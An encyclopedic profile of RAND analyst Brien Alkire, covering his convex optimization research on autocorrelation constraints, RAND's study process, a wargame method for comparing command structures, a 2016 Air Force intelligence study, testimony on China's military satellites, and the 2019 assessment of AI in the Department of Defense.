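# Brien Alkire: his career at RAND and his research on defense and artificial intelligence

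## Education, engineering work and career at RAND

Brien Alkire is an electrical engineer who works as a defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the government. He has written on drones, intelligence analysis, command and control (the people, authority and communications through which commanders direct military forces), space warfare and, since 2019, artificial intelligence. His RAND staff profile, *Brien Alkire*, lists him as of 2026 as a senior operations researcher, a professor of policy analysis at the RAND School of Public Policy, and director of the fellows program in Project AIR FORCE, the RAND center that does studies for the US Air Force and Space Force. Operations research uses mathematical models to help organizations make decisions.

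Before RAND, Alkire developed systems, software and circuits for defense and commercial applications. He trained as an algorithm designer, concentrating on optimization, signal processing and communications, and received his doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he has also been a lecturer. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Brien Alkire* page dates the degree to 2003. He was at RAND by April 2004, when RAND (2004) announced a study he had co-written on the US Coast Guard's plan to modernize its ships and aircraft. He has since served as associate program director and acting program director.

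He is the first author of a 2010 study of drones for the Navy and a 2016 study of Air Force intelligence analysis. He also developed a tabletop exercise for assessing command-and-control organizations, which RAND published in 2018. In April 2025, he testified to a congressional commission on China's military space forces. He co-authored a 2019 assessment of the use of artificial intelligence in the US Department of Defense (DoD) and a 2025 survey of algorithmic improvement, which means changing a method to get the same performance with less computation, or better performance with the same amount. In his doctoral research, he looked for this kind of improvement in a different field.

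### The optimization research with Vandenberghe

Alkire's adviser at UCLA was Lieven Vandenberghe, who works on convex optimization. A problem is convex when the set of allowed solutions has no holes or dents and the function to minimize is bowl-shaped, so a solution better than all its neighbors is the best overall. Their papers cover convex problems whose unknowns must form an autocorrelation sequence.

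Take a signal as a list of numbers y₀, y₁, …, yₙ. Slide a copy of it along by k places, multiply the numbers that overlap and add up the products. The sum, xₖ, measures how much the signal resembles itself at that shift, and the sums for all the shifts make up the autocorrelation sequence. For the two-number signal (1, 1) the sequence is x₀ = 2, x₁ = 1. From the sequence one gets the power spectrum, the signal's power at each frequency ω:

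X(ω) = x₀ + 2x₁ cos ω + 2x₂ cos 2ω + … + 2xₙ cos nω

Power is never negative, so X(ω) must be zero or more at every frequency. Conversely, if X(ω) is never negative, some signal has that sequence as its autocorrelation. This is a theorem of Riesz and Fejér, which Vandenberghe (2003) sets out in *Nonnegative polynomials, SDP formulations, and primal-dual interior-point methods*. No signal has the autocorrelation sequence x₀ = 1, x₁ = 1, because its spectrum is −1 at 180 degrees.

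Filter design is a problem in which computing with x is easier than computing with the signal. Each output of the filter is a weighted sum of recent inputs, and the designer looks for weights that keep the filter's response between a floor and a ceiling in each band of frequencies. The floor makes the problem non-convex. If a set of weights satisfies it, so does the same set with every sign reversed, but the average of the two is a filter that outputs nothing, which violates the floor. Writing the floor and ceiling in terms of the autocorrelation of the weights turns both into linear constraints and removes this non-convexity. Alkire and Vandenberghe (2001), in *Interior-point methods for magnitude filter design*, applied their method to this problem. The designer solves for x and then recovers the weights from it. To ensure that x is an autocorrelation sequence, the method must enforce X(ω)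 ≥ 0 at infinitely many frequencies.

A common shortcut is to require the spectrum to be nonnegative only at a finite sample of frequencies. Each sampled frequency gives one linear inequality, which any standard solver can handle, but the spectrum can still be negative between samples. For example, the sequence x₀ = 1, x₁ = −0.9, x₂ = 0.4 passes a check at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, where the spectrum is 0, 0.2 and 3.6. At 60 degrees, however, the spectrum is −0.3. A finer grid makes such failures smaller but doesn't rule them out.

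An exact test does exist. A sequence is an autocorrelation sequence precisely when some symmetric, positive semidefinite matrix has diagonals that add up to it, with the main diagonal summing to x₀, the next one to x₁, and so on. (A matrix is positive semidefinite if multiplying it by any vector on both sides gives a result of at least zero.) Many matrices share the same diagonal sums, so the computer has to search among them. In *Convex optimization problems involving finite autocorrelation sequences*, Alkire and Vandenberghe (2002) report that this takes n(n+1)/2 extra variables for a sequence of length n, or 5,050 for a sequence of 100 numbers.

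Those variables make the problem slow to solve with the standard solvers, which use interior-point methods. An interior-point method approaches the optimum in steps through the inside of the allowed region and solves a system of linear equations at every step. Solving m equations in m unknowns takes on the order of m³ operations. Here m grows like n², so each step takes on the order of n⁶ operations.

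Alkire and Vandenberghe avoided this problem by using the dual, a companion problem that has the same optimal value under mild conditions. The unknown matrix in the dual has a single number repeated along each diagonal, so about n numbers determine the matrix, and the thousands of auxiliary variables drop out. The solver still has to set up its equations at every step, and their coefficients are long sums of products taken along diagonals. A discrete Fourier transform, the standard tool for splitting a signal into frequencies, converts these sums into entry-by-entry multiplications, which require much less computation. Vandenberghe credits the 2002 paper with using the transform in this way and works through the same technique for a related solver. *Handling Nonnegative Constraints in Spectral Estimation* (2001), a paper for a conference held in the autumn of 2000, reports a reduction from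 O(n⁶) to O(n³) operations per iteration. The notation gives the rate of growth and omits constant factors.

The size of that gain depends on the comparison. In *Structured Low-Rank Matrix Approximation in Signal Processing*, a dissertation that Vandenberghe also supervised, Chao (2018) gives the n⁶ figure for general-purpose solvers applied to the original problem, but n⁴ for the same solvers applied to the dual. Using a general-purpose solver on the dual would therefore already have achieved much of the reduction, and the custom solver removes one more factor of n. Chao's own method reduces the computation per iteration further, to roughly n², though it belongs to a family of simpler methods that usually take more iterations.

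| Method | Growth in operations per iteration | Effect of doubling n |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose solver, original problem | n⁶ | 64 times the work |
| General-purpose solver, dual problem | n⁴ | 16 times |
| Custom interior-point solver, 2000–2002 | n³ | 8 times |
| Chao's first-order method, 2018 | about n² | about 4 times |

### How RAND commissions, staffs and reviews its studies

RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, with the backing of the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Whereas a student and an adviser at UCLA could pick a problem because it was interesting, RAND says its research topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". It does keep some philanthropic money and a modest endowment for subjects too new or too urgent to attract a client.

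RAND does much of its defense work through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organizations run and the US government funds for independent analysis. RAND operates four, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for DoD, now also called the Department of War. Most of Alkire's published work comes from two of them. Project AIR FORCE dates to 1946 and is the only Air Force FFRDC that does studies and analyses rather than systems engineering or laboratory science. The National Defense Research Institute works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy and other defense bodies. It conducted the 2004 Coast Guard study and the 2010 Navy study.

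The sponsor has a good deal of say over what gets studied. The U.S. Air Force's budget request for fiscal 2015 described a steering group, under the Vice Chief of Staff, that reviews, monitors and approves Project AIR FORCE's research each year. Every project also needs a general, or a civilian of equivalent rank, to sponsor it and stay involved. According to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* page, sponsors ask for far more of analysts' time each year than the department's ceiling allows. So when Alkire publishes on a subject, it is probably because someone in the armed forces wanted an answer. He may have been interested in the subject too, but the list of reports can't show whether he was.

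RAND then puts together a team, borrowing researchers from their departments for the project. XPRIZE's *Dr. Melissa Rowe*, a biography of the RAND vice president responsible for research staff, lists 1,600 scientists and analysts in five departments. The division that runs the National Defense Research Institute chooses a mix of subject experts and methods specialists for each project, according to RAND's *About NSRD*. An engineer with a background in optimization might build the model for one study and lead the next.

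RAND reviews its research at several points. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), the latest revision of rules that date from 1997, comes with guidance for applying the rules at the start of a project, partway through, and when reviewers examine the finished product. Teams are asked to document their assumptions, data, methods and limitations as fully as is feasible. RAND also screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses who paid for its published research. This is RAND's own account of a process it runs itself, whereas the 2002 optimization paper went to an outside journal, *Mathematical Programming*. A report can also be published well after its analysis is finished. *Applications for Navy unmanned aircraft systems* (Alkire, 2010) presented the results of a study that the team had completed in September 2008.

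### Attributing joint reports

*The U.S. Coast Guard's Deepwater Force Modernization Plan* (Birkler, Alkire and colleagues, 2004) carries RAND's standard notice that its publications do not necessarily reflect the views of clients and sponsors. The notice does not distinguish one author's views from another's, and RAND reports often have many authors. The 2016 study of intelligence analysis has fifteen, a 2018 comparison of ways to command air operations in the Pacific has nine, and a 2020 report on keeping space missions running has eleven.

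The order of the names gives some limited evidence of Alkire's role. He is second of seven on the Coast Guard study, but everyone after John Birkler is listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. The three larger reports each list two names out of alphabetical order, then the rest alphabetically. Alkire comes first on all three, so he presumably led them. Even so, he may not have held every view in them. An author who doubts one recommendation out of ten can sign in good conscience, and reviewers may have asked for changes to the wording. His name on a joint report is good evidence that he worked on the subject and accepted the text as a whole, but weak evidence that he agreed with any particular sentence.

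Of the eight works RAND selects for Alkire's profile, only the 2025 testimony has no co-author, but credit for methods is a little easier to assign. RAND names Alkire as the developer of the command-and-control exercise, although he wrote the report that describes it with Sherrill Lingel and Lawrence Hanser. There is even less doubt about his contribution to the optimization research, since he was the sole author of a dissertation with almost the same title as the 2002 paper.

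For that testimony, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. Brien Alkire* gave his total as more than fifty peer-reviewed RAND reports, and by 2026 RAND counted more than sixty. RAND's website lists 23 items under his name. RAND does classified research for the government and delivers the findings to decision-makers, which probably explains much of the gap. Any judgment of Alkire's work from the open record therefore rests on well under half of it.

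## Air Force, Navy and space studies: exercises, models and expert testimony

The RAND method most closely associated with Alkire is a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which experts work through a scenario without moving real forces. He developed it for a project on who should direct air operations in the Pacific. Pacific Air Forces, the Air Force command for the region, sponsored the project in 2015 and 2016. The regional commander in Hawaii can run an operation directly or hand it to a task force based nearer the action. An enemy could disrupt the long-distance communications that a headquarters in Hawaii relies on. A forward headquarters depends less on those communications but may be within range of enemy missiles.

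Wargames seldom help in choosing a command structure, because the players usually practice with one the organizers have already picked. *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* (Alkire, Lingel and Hanser, 2018) explains how to compare two structures.

### How the exercise works

The exercise adapts assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army in the 1990s to find the weak points of a strategic plan. Planners list the assumptions that must be true for the plan to work and ask which could turn out false. Alkire and his co-authors treat a command structure as the plan.

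Between 12 and 24 people from different services and specialties meet for about a day and a half. A facilitator describes the scenario in the past tense, as an operation that has already succeeded. In the sample scenario, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Philippines, and US forces delivered 25 million pounds of relief cargo and went home. Participants receive organization charts for the two structures and a description of who has authority over which forces. They work backward rather than planning moves, asking what must have been true of command and control for each part of the operation to go well. The past tense may also discourage them from "fighting the scenario", or arguing that events would never have happened that way.

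The group aims to list 10 to 30 assumptions, such as that the air commander could communicate with forward forces. Participants first decide whether the failure of each assumption would have hurt the operation, however unlikely that failure was. If it would have, they decide under which structures failure was plausible, and the assumption counts as a risk for those structures. If they can't agree on whether failure was plausible, they may instead say under which structure it was more likely.

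Participants consider resilience next but do not score it. For each risk, they propose shaping actions, which help prevent the failure, and hedging actions, which help once it has happened. For example, assigning a team to defend the main communication link against cyberattack is a shaping action, while using an airborne relay to provide another link is a hedging action. Participants also name signposts, the warning signs that an assumption is about to fail.

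To rank the risks, participants use software that shows them two at a time, and they choose which matters more. The method goes back to L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that things people can't measure directly still have positions on a scale. The farther apart two items are, the more consistently people pick the higher one, so one can estimate the positions from the choices. With n risks there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 91 for 14 risks. To save time, the software divides the pairs among the participants and guarantees only one judgment for each. Alkire and his co-authors call the result a consensus ranking, but a comparison may reflect only one person's opinion.

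Here is a small invented example. Participants compare a distant headquarters with a forward one and list five assumptions about an evacuation.

| Assumption (invented) | Would failure hurt? | Plausible with distant headquarters? | Plausible with forward headquarters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link to the aircraft works | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enough transport aircraft are available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
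| The headquarters is safe from missiles | Yes | No | Yes |
| The headquarters staff assembles in time | Yes | No | Yes |
| All units use the same briefing format | No | – | – |

The briefing format is excluded. The distant headquarters has two risks and the forward one has three, with transport aircraft common to both. The four distinct risks make six pairs to compare. Suppose the communication link is judged more important in all three of its comparisons, transport in two, missiles in one and staffing in none. The forward headquarters then has more risks, but the distant one has the most important risk, the communication link. The method has no formula for weighing the number of risks against their importance, so the organizers report the counts, the ranking and the proposed actions side by side, and the commander has to choose.

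The counts need careful reading because a barely plausible failure adds as much to the total as an almost certain one. The total also depends on wording, since a group that splits "communications work" into three assumptions may count three risks instead of one.

Alkire and his co-authors point out a more basic limit. The exercise assumes the operation succeeded, so it can't show whether one structure would have made success more likely than another. They warn that this could lead to faulty conclusions when the outcome depends largely on command and control. The exercise also holds each structure fixed, but commanders in real operations often reorganize as events unfold. Organizers could script such changes into the scenario, but Alkire and his co-authors describe measuring the contribution of command and control to success as an open research problem.

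### The comparison of Pacific air operations

In *Command and Control of Joint Air Operations in the Pacific*, Alkire, Lingel and colleagues (2018) applied the exercise to the Philippine earthquake and to a war with a near-peer competitor that begins when a state seizes a contested island. For each scenario, the team compared direct command by the regional commander with command by task forces, two for the war and one for the relief operation. Eleven people, one fewer than the guide's recommended minimum, took part over two and a half days. They included Air Force and Navy pilots, an Army signals officer, a Marine logistician and a former deputy assistant secretary of defense.

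| Measure | War, regional commander | War, task forces | Relief, regional commander | Relief, task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risks under this structure only | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Air Force staff needed | 447 | 944 | 253 | 444 |
| Layers of command | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct reports to the regional commander | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The team estimated the staffing figures by reading doctrine and regulations to learn what each post does, setting a baseline and adding people for round-the-clock work. The last two rows come from the organization charts. More direct reports may give a commander more options, but an extra layer may slow decisions.

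The team also measured how densely each organization is connected. If C is the number of reporting links, formal and informal, the index is

(C − C_min) / (C_max − C_min)

An organization with nine posts needs at least 8 links to connect them all and can have at most 36. With 10 links, it has 2 of the 28 possible links above the minimum, so it scores 2/28, or about 0.07. The team found no research on what a good score would be, so the index describes a structure but doesn't show whether it is good.

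Alkire and colleagues call the war result, ten risks for the task forces against four for the regional commander, perhaps the most significant difference between the structures in that scenario. Most of the gap, however, comes from the fallback method used to judge likelihood for nine of the 14 assumptions about the war. For these nine, participants said only which structure made failure more likely, naming the task forces in seven cases and the regional commander in two. The team counted each as a risk for the worse structure and as no risk for the other. Counting only the plain yes answers gives the task forces three risks and the regional commander two. The exercise therefore supports the claim that task forces would be more exposed on most points, but not that they would be two and a half times as risky.

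In the relief scenario, six risks were specific to the regional commander and six to the task force. Participants found hedging actions for four of the task force's risks and none of the regional commander's. The team thought this might mean the task force is more resilient, but acknowledged that more time might have produced more hedges. When the team later asked participants which structure they would prefer for each risk, they mostly chose the regional commander. Only one group did the exercise, so there is no way to tell how much a second group's answers would have differed.

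The team cautioned against applying the comparison to other structures or scenarios. It recommended that the Air Force add the exercise to its existing wargames and keep building up communications equipment that can travel with a force. It also suggested that the air operations center in Hawaii practice writing its daily orders for several commanders at once, and run a separate cycle of orders for disaster relief. An order typically takes 72 hours to go from first guidance to execution, which is slow for earthquake relief.

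### The 2016 study of intelligence analysis

Alkire had earlier led a study that used surveys, interviews and military history to examine whether Air Force intelligence analysts were ready for a kind of war that most of them had never experienced (Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues, *Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence*, 2016). Abbie Tingstad, the second author, also co-wrote the 2019 assessment of artificial intelligence in DoD.

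Nearly three-quarters of active-duty Air Force personnel had joined after September 11, 2001, while the US military was concentrating on counterterrorism and counterinsurgency. Some of the consequences became clear in the 2011 air campaign in Libya, when intelligence on targets was inadequate at the start and approval to use aircraft with video cameras came too late. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, who led Air Force intelligence, asked RAND what the service should learn from past operations and what new challenges its analysts would face.

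The team gathered hundreds of observations from official reports on past operations, other literature, interviews and a survey that 54 of 250 people answered. Its interviewees ranged from a former Secretary of the Air Force to an enlisted airman just back from supporting special operations. The team also visited NASA and Google and talked to television producers, who also manage large amounts of video. It formed hypotheses from some of this material and tested them on independent samples.

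The team kept an observation only if it identified a specific problem or good practice and had some supporting evidence. One expert said that the Air Force would need to make more use of open sources, but the team dropped the remark because it wasn't clear what experience it was based on. The researchers then grouped the remaining observations by theme and kept those that recurred in independent sources, which left nine lessons.

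The screening made it harder for one researcher or one vivid story to dominate. The team acknowledged that it also removed problems only one person had noticed. The researchers did not have the resources to verify the evidence behind each observation, so the lessons are best read as what many experienced people believed. One unsurprising lesson was that the United States has repeatedly faced security challenges it didn't plan for.

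The most useful lessons distinguish methods of analysis from background knowledge. An analyst who has traced phone calls among Taliban leaders can use similar reasoning to study an air defense network, but may know little about the radars, the missiles or the enemy's doctrine, and would have no time to learn in a fast war. General training in critical thinking can cover the methods, but the knowledge takes years to build. The team found this knowledge insufficient for most missions other than irregular warfare, especially at the tactical and operational levels. It also found that nobody had clearly defined who does which analysis in a major war, that the Air Force could use its reservists better, and that military careers make it hard to develop deep expertise.

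The team looked ahead by examining planning scenarios, wargames and campaign simulations and working out what analysis each operation would have required. It expected faster conflicts and more fighting in space and cyberspace. It also expected analysts to have too much data overall but too little from the most important places, because adversaries would keep US sensors away.

Its eight recommendations followed from these findings:

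- set up a committee to divide responsibilities among analysts;
- revise doctrine that assumed irregular warfare;
- create a professional development program for analysts;
- send out mobile teams to teach courses on space and cyber intelligence;
- organize mentoring;
- give priority to some postings in other intelligence agencies;
- adopt shared information technology and better software tools;
- hold exercises that practice analysis for a major war.

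### Automation, and RAND's later work on AI

The advice on software was a response to the volume of surveillance video. RAND had warned in an earlier report that the Air Force would need 100,000 video analysts by the end of the 2010s if people kept reviewing the video by hand. Alkire and colleagues concluded that some automation was unavoidable, but they wanted it to change what analysts did rather than replace them.

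They distinguished tools that help a person do a task from tools that do the whole task. They ranked tasks by how much information an analyst has to combine, from interpreting one image to all-source analysis, which draws on every available source to judge what an adversary intends. For work with a single type of data, they favored tools that help people. Fully automatic tools tended to work only for narrow jobs, such as identifying ships with a particular sensor. People often distrusted these tools, and the team noted that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a colleague's.

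The team thought nobody could predict what tools analysts would need for combining several types of data. It therefore recommended software that lets analysts build their own tools by connecting blocks on a screen, without knowing how to program. It also repeated an earlier RAND proposal to stop examining all data as it arrives. Software would label and store everything, and analysts would retrieve what they needed when a question came up. Their workload would then depend on the number of questions instead of the number of sensors.

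The 2016 report also included forecasts from a RAND study of the previous year. Tools to assist with predictions might arrive by 2020, and software that could classify vehicles in crowded scenes would probably come only after 2025. Software that could predict an event such as a terrorist attack on its own would come in 2030 at the earliest, and many experts doubted it would ever exist. Alkire's team judged it highly unlikely that machines would fully take over all-source analysis in the foreseeable future. This judgment now looks weaker than the rest, since large language models can read and compare reports from many sources, which is a good part of the job. The advice about shared data and trust holds up better because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

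Five years later, some of the same researchers returned to the subject, this time focusing on AI. In *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) studied the Air Force system that processes and analyzes data from its surveillance aircraft and other sensors. They found that analysts were often too busy with routine tasks to do the larger strategic analyses that future threats required. They thought AI could help if the Air Force introduced it properly and had analysts with the right skills, but that it would not solve the problem by itself. The researchers included four of Alkire's former co-authors. Tingstad, Lance Menthe and Amado Cordova had worked on the 2016 study, and Sherrill Lingel had co-written the guide to the exercise. Alkire is not one of the technical volume's eleven authors, so its advice on AI can't be attributed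 to him.

### Testimony on China's military satellites

After Alkire testified on April 3, 2025, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent him a written question about how China's armed forces depend on space and how vulnerable they believe this makes them. He replied on April 23 in *The Expansion of China's Military Space and Counterspace Capabilities* (Alkire, 2025), which states that the opinions are his alone and not RAND's.

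He reported that China had increased its number of communication satellites twelvefold in eight years, or about 36 percent a year. China also has several projects to put large numbers of communication satellites into low orbit, as SpaceX has done with Starlink.

Alkire connected this growth to long-range precision strikes, which need some satellites to find the target, others to relay its location to commanders, and navigation satellites to help guide the weapon. China has hundreds of satellites that can find targets. Two of them, launched in 2023, take images from geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 kilometers up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Imaging satellites more commonly fly at around 600 kilometers, because the smallest detail a telescope can distinguish grows in proportion to distance. A telescope that could distinguish features half a meter apart from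 600 kilometers would manage only about 30 meters from geostationary orbit. That is too coarse for most purposes but may be enough to spot an aircraft carrier, which is over 300 meters long, and the satellite can watch the same area continuously. Alkire inferred that China likely depends on these two satellites to monitor American carriers and perhaps to target them.

Much of the reply is inference of this kind. Alkire reasoned from what the satellites can do and from published assessments, several of them by US military intelligence, so he used the word "likely." His evidence on how vulnerable China feels is more indirect. He cited RAND colleagues who had found that China's leaders assume the United States is very hostile and very capable, and that Chinese military researchers insist Starlink satellites carry equipment for attacking other satellites. He also treated China's effort to build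 a similar network as a sign of how it sees the threat. But as he noted, China probably also fears falling behind the United States in space, which would be reason enough to build one.

China's dependence on satellites could make it more cautious, since it would have more to lose if a war spread to orbit. But Alkire expected China to keep developing ways to attack other countries' satellites and to keep building networks that can survive losses. These trends could weaken China's restraint, because a military that can keep operating after losing some satellites has less to fear from a war in space.

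## Interviews and case studies: the 2019 assessment of AI in the Department of Defense

Alkire worked on *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton et al., 2019), a study that relied mainly on interviews. It assessed how well DoD could build or buy AI, test it, and keep it running across the whole department rather than in a few pilot projects.

The study grew out of Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, signed in August 2018, in which Congress required DoD to name a senior official to coordinate its work on AI. Subsection (e) gave that official a year to study advances in AI and DoD's competitiveness in the field, and to recommend how DoD should organize, recruit and share data. In December 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), asked RAND's National Defense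 Research Institute for an independent assessment along these lines. DoD had created the JAIC that summer to spread the use of AI.

The congressional staffers who had drafted the law met the researchers in January 2019 and narrowed the task. Although the law used the word "competitiveness", they wanted an assessment of DoD itself, not a comparison with China or Russia. They already had plenty of reports on AI technologies, though they thought some "myth busting" would be useful.

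The lead author, Danielle Tarraf, specializes in control theory, the mathematics of making systems behave as intended. According to XPRIZE's *Danielle Tarraf*, she received her doctorate from MIT in 2006 and taught electrical and computer engineering at Johns Hopkins before joining RAND.

Alkire is listed fourth of 24 authors because he comes first alphabetically in a group of eight that follows the first three names. A second alphabetical group of thirteen comes after it. The grouping suggests that he contributed more than those in the second group, who include Abbie Tingstad, his co-author on the 2016 intelligence study. The researchers worked in four subteams, but the report does not name their members, so there is no record of what he did. The report lists optimization among the team's skills, but that was one of Tarraf's interests as well as Alkire's.

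### How the team gathered its evidence

The team held 68 interviews in government (59 of them within DoD), 25 in industry and nine at universities. Most lasted about an hour. The interviewers took notes instead of recording, so that people would speak freely, and promised not to name anyone. A third subteam wrote six historical case studies, and a fourth reviewed DoD's spending on AI. The results of the spending review are in an annex that RAND has not released to the public.

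The researchers organized their questions under six dimensions:

- organization: strategy, resources, and who has authority over what;
- advancement: research, prototypes and testing;
- adoption: buying, fielding and maintaining the technology, and changing how people work so that they use it well;
- innovation: the internal culture, and ways to bring in ideas and people from outside;
- data: the data themselves, the rules for using them, and the storage and computing they require;
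- talent: recruiting, developing and keeping the right people.

Only the data dimension is specific to AI. The staffers had asked for a framework that DoD could reuse for other technologies.

One researcher for each dimension then labeled the relevant passages in all the interview notes. This kept the labels consistent, but the team did without the usual check of having a second person label the same passages independently. The team made what it called informed judgments about which views were correct, rather than simply counting opinions. It rejected some common views, including the belief of many interviewees that testing AI was the same problem as testing software.

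The case studies covered DoD's earlier experience with AI, software, cyber forces, drones, the high-technology weapons programs of the 1970s, and Big Safari, an Air Force office that quickly modifies aircraft for reconnaissance. The researchers chose the cases from suggestions by RAND colleagues and did not try to compare them, so the cases work better as examples than as proof of a general rule.

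In one example, the Pentagon's research agency began funding a five-year, $3 million speech recognition program in 1971. When the researchers demonstrated three finished systems in 1976, they and the agency could not agree whether the program had met its goals, because nobody had fully specified the test at the start. DoD had more success with drones, expanding its fleet from 167 in 2002 to more than 7,000 in 2011. The team thought clear numerical goals had probably helped, along with the pressure of two wars.

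### Three classes of military AI

Tarraf and colleagues found no agreement on a definition of AI among their interviewees or in official documents, so they declined to define it. Instead, they classified its uses by four factors: how much control DoD has over the environment; how much data, computing power and communication capacity is available; how fast the system must respond; and how much harm a failure would do.

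Enterprise AI, which includes personnel, financial and medical record systems, has the easiest conditions on all four factors. Operational AI, which is used in combat, has the hardest. Mission-support AI, which includes logistics planning and Project Maven, falls in between. Project Maven uses machine learning to help analysts search drone video. The table shows how the factors apply to one example of each type.

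| Factor | Medical records (enterprise) | Project Maven (mission support) | Patriot missile defense (operational) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the environment | High, since DoD runs the systems | Partial: drones film in a war zone, but computers in the United States process the video | Low, since the enemy decides when and how to attack |
| Resources | Ample, or obtainable | Ample computing, but footage of rare targets may be scarce | Mostly what the unit has with it |
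| Time to respond | Hours or days | Varies with the mission | Seconds |
| Harm from failure | Usually recoverable | Analysts may miss a target or pursue a false one | Deaths, including on one's own side |

The last entry is not hypothetical. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one.

The factors tend to rise and fall together, so the team could place the three classes along one line, with blurred boundaries between them. The factors are still independent in principle. A system for jamming enemy radar, for instance, has to be very fast, but its mistakes may do little harm.

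The classification explains why AI that succeeds commercially may not succeed on a battlefield. A system that recognizes cats in pictures from the web has many labeled pictures to learn from and all the time it needs. Recognizing missile launchers in satellite images may look like the same task to a user, but that system may have few examples, a poor connection and an enemy who hides the launchers.

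Commercial developers may also optimize for the wrong measure. Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds:

precision = correct alerts / all alerts

recall = correct alerts / all real objects

Suppose a set of images contains 100 launchers. One system raises 50 alerts, of which 48 are correct, so its precision is 96 percent and its recall is 48 percent. Another raises 300 alerts, of which 95 are correct, so its precision is about 32 percent and its recall is 95 percent. The first system would be better for a search engine, because users want relevant results at the top and don't mind missing a few. Analysts looking for launchers would usually prefer the second, because they can dismiss false alerts but can't examine a launcher the system missed.

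The team used this analysis to derive a rule of thumb, which *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021) briefly restates. If DoD invested steadily from 2019, it could expect to use enterprise AI widely within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten, and most operational AI after more than ten. These estimates are for wide use of new technology, and individual systems could arrive sooner, especially in electronic warfare or where an unreliable system would be better than none.

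The interviews provided some support for this order. In 15 of them, people with technical backgrounds put enterprise AI closest to deployment and operational AI furthest away. In three others, people saw easy opportunities in all three classes. However, one interviewee said operational AI might face less red tape, because DoD changes how it fights more readily than how it does its paperwork.

### What the team found

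The JAIC had little power to carry out its large mission. Other parts of DoD had to coordinate with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, but it could not redirect their money or stop their projects. It had no five-year plan, and the researchers couldn't establish whether it could submit its own long-term budget requests. Its first staff were mostly officers on six-month loans from the services, and at the time of the interviews it expected to lose 70 percent of its people. The services' own AI organizations were not obviously stronger. In the Air Force, for example, a captain, a fairly junior officer, was co-leading the organization.

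DoD's AI strategy also lacked baselines and metrics, so nobody could tell whether it was working. People inside DoD disagreed on whether the JAIC should be a powerful agency or a small center for standards and advice. The team thought that DoD had not decided what the JAIC was for, and that the disagreement was more than poor communication.

The team concluded that existing testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI would perform safely, particularly in systems where an error could kill someone. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a system will behave correctly, but such proofs rarely work for large systems. They can also run simulations, though these may leave out whatever causes trouble in the real world. With machine learning, engineers must also check the training data and test a system again each time they retrain it.

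Some companies monitor their systems in use instead. This works if they can spot a failure early, tolerate its consequences and switch the system off. A bank can often do all three, but a ship's crew under missile attack may not be able to do any of them. The team asked eight interviewees about adversarial attacks, in which an opponent feeds a system misleading inputs. All eight considered them a serious problem without a clear technical solution.

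The assessment also found problems with DoD's data. DoD discarded much of what it could have collected, partly because its software was designed as if storage were scarce. Analysts might wait most of a year for access to existing data and then need up to six months to understand them. An Army database might give the number of tanks at a base without specifying whether the count covered only working tanks, only tanks assigned to a certain unit, or every tank on the site. Officials sometimes saw different figures for the same thing in consecutive briefings. Even enterprise AI, the easiest class, depends on solving these problems.

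DoD could not count its AI specialists because it had no agreed definition of the term and spread them across job categories such as engineer and operations researcher. It also struggled to recruit them. Companies paid more and hired faster, and specialists in industry changed jobs every two to four years, whereas DoD built its careers around long service. Interviewees in industry and universities thought DoD could compete by offering important work and hard problems. The team pointed out that such work is less attractive if people can't talk about it.

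### The recommendations

The team made four strategic recommendations, which would require major institutional change, and seven narrower tactical ones.

| Area | Strategic | Tactical |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Match the authority and resources of AI organizations to their mission | The JAIC writes a five-year plan with baselines and metrics; the services' AI organizations do the same; the JAIC regularly reviews AI spending across DoD; it holds regular technical workshops |
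| Testing and adoption | Advance the science and practice of testing AI, with the JAIC coordinating | Every AI project has a budget for testing; all agencies connect researchers, developers and operators |
| Data and innovation | Treat data as a critical resource, and collect and share more of them | DoD releases some data sets to outside AI researchers |
| Talent | Make it easier to move in and out of DoD, and be more open about the work | – |

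The team offered two ways to fix the organization. Congress could help give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff. Alternatively, DoD could strengthen a central AI organization in each service and bring their leaders together in a council under the JAIC's director. The second option would probably not need new legislation and would take account of the services' traditional independence.

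The argument for central control rested largely on the experience of companies that had adopted AI successfully, plus some research on managing change. One interviewee in industry believed that decentralizing too early would have damaged the effort. But a chief executive can give orders that a Pentagon office cannot, and the team acknowledged that DoD resembles a conglomerate more than a single company. There is therefore better evidence that the JAIC was weak than that a stronger JAIC would have succeeded.

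### Limits of the study

The study's recommendation to give the JAIC more power should be read with caution because the JAIC paid for the study. However, the researchers also criticized the JAIC for lacking a plan, and officials elsewhere in DoD described the same confusion about its role. The outside reviewer was Frank Kendall, who had overseen DoD's weapons purchases and later became Secretary of the Air Force.

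Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that their sample might be biased because it depended partly on who was available and willing to talk. This problem was worst in industry, where they had wanted more interviews. They did not interview intelligence agencies, the national laboratories or other federally funded research centers, some of which might have known more about operational AI and testing than the people they interviewed.

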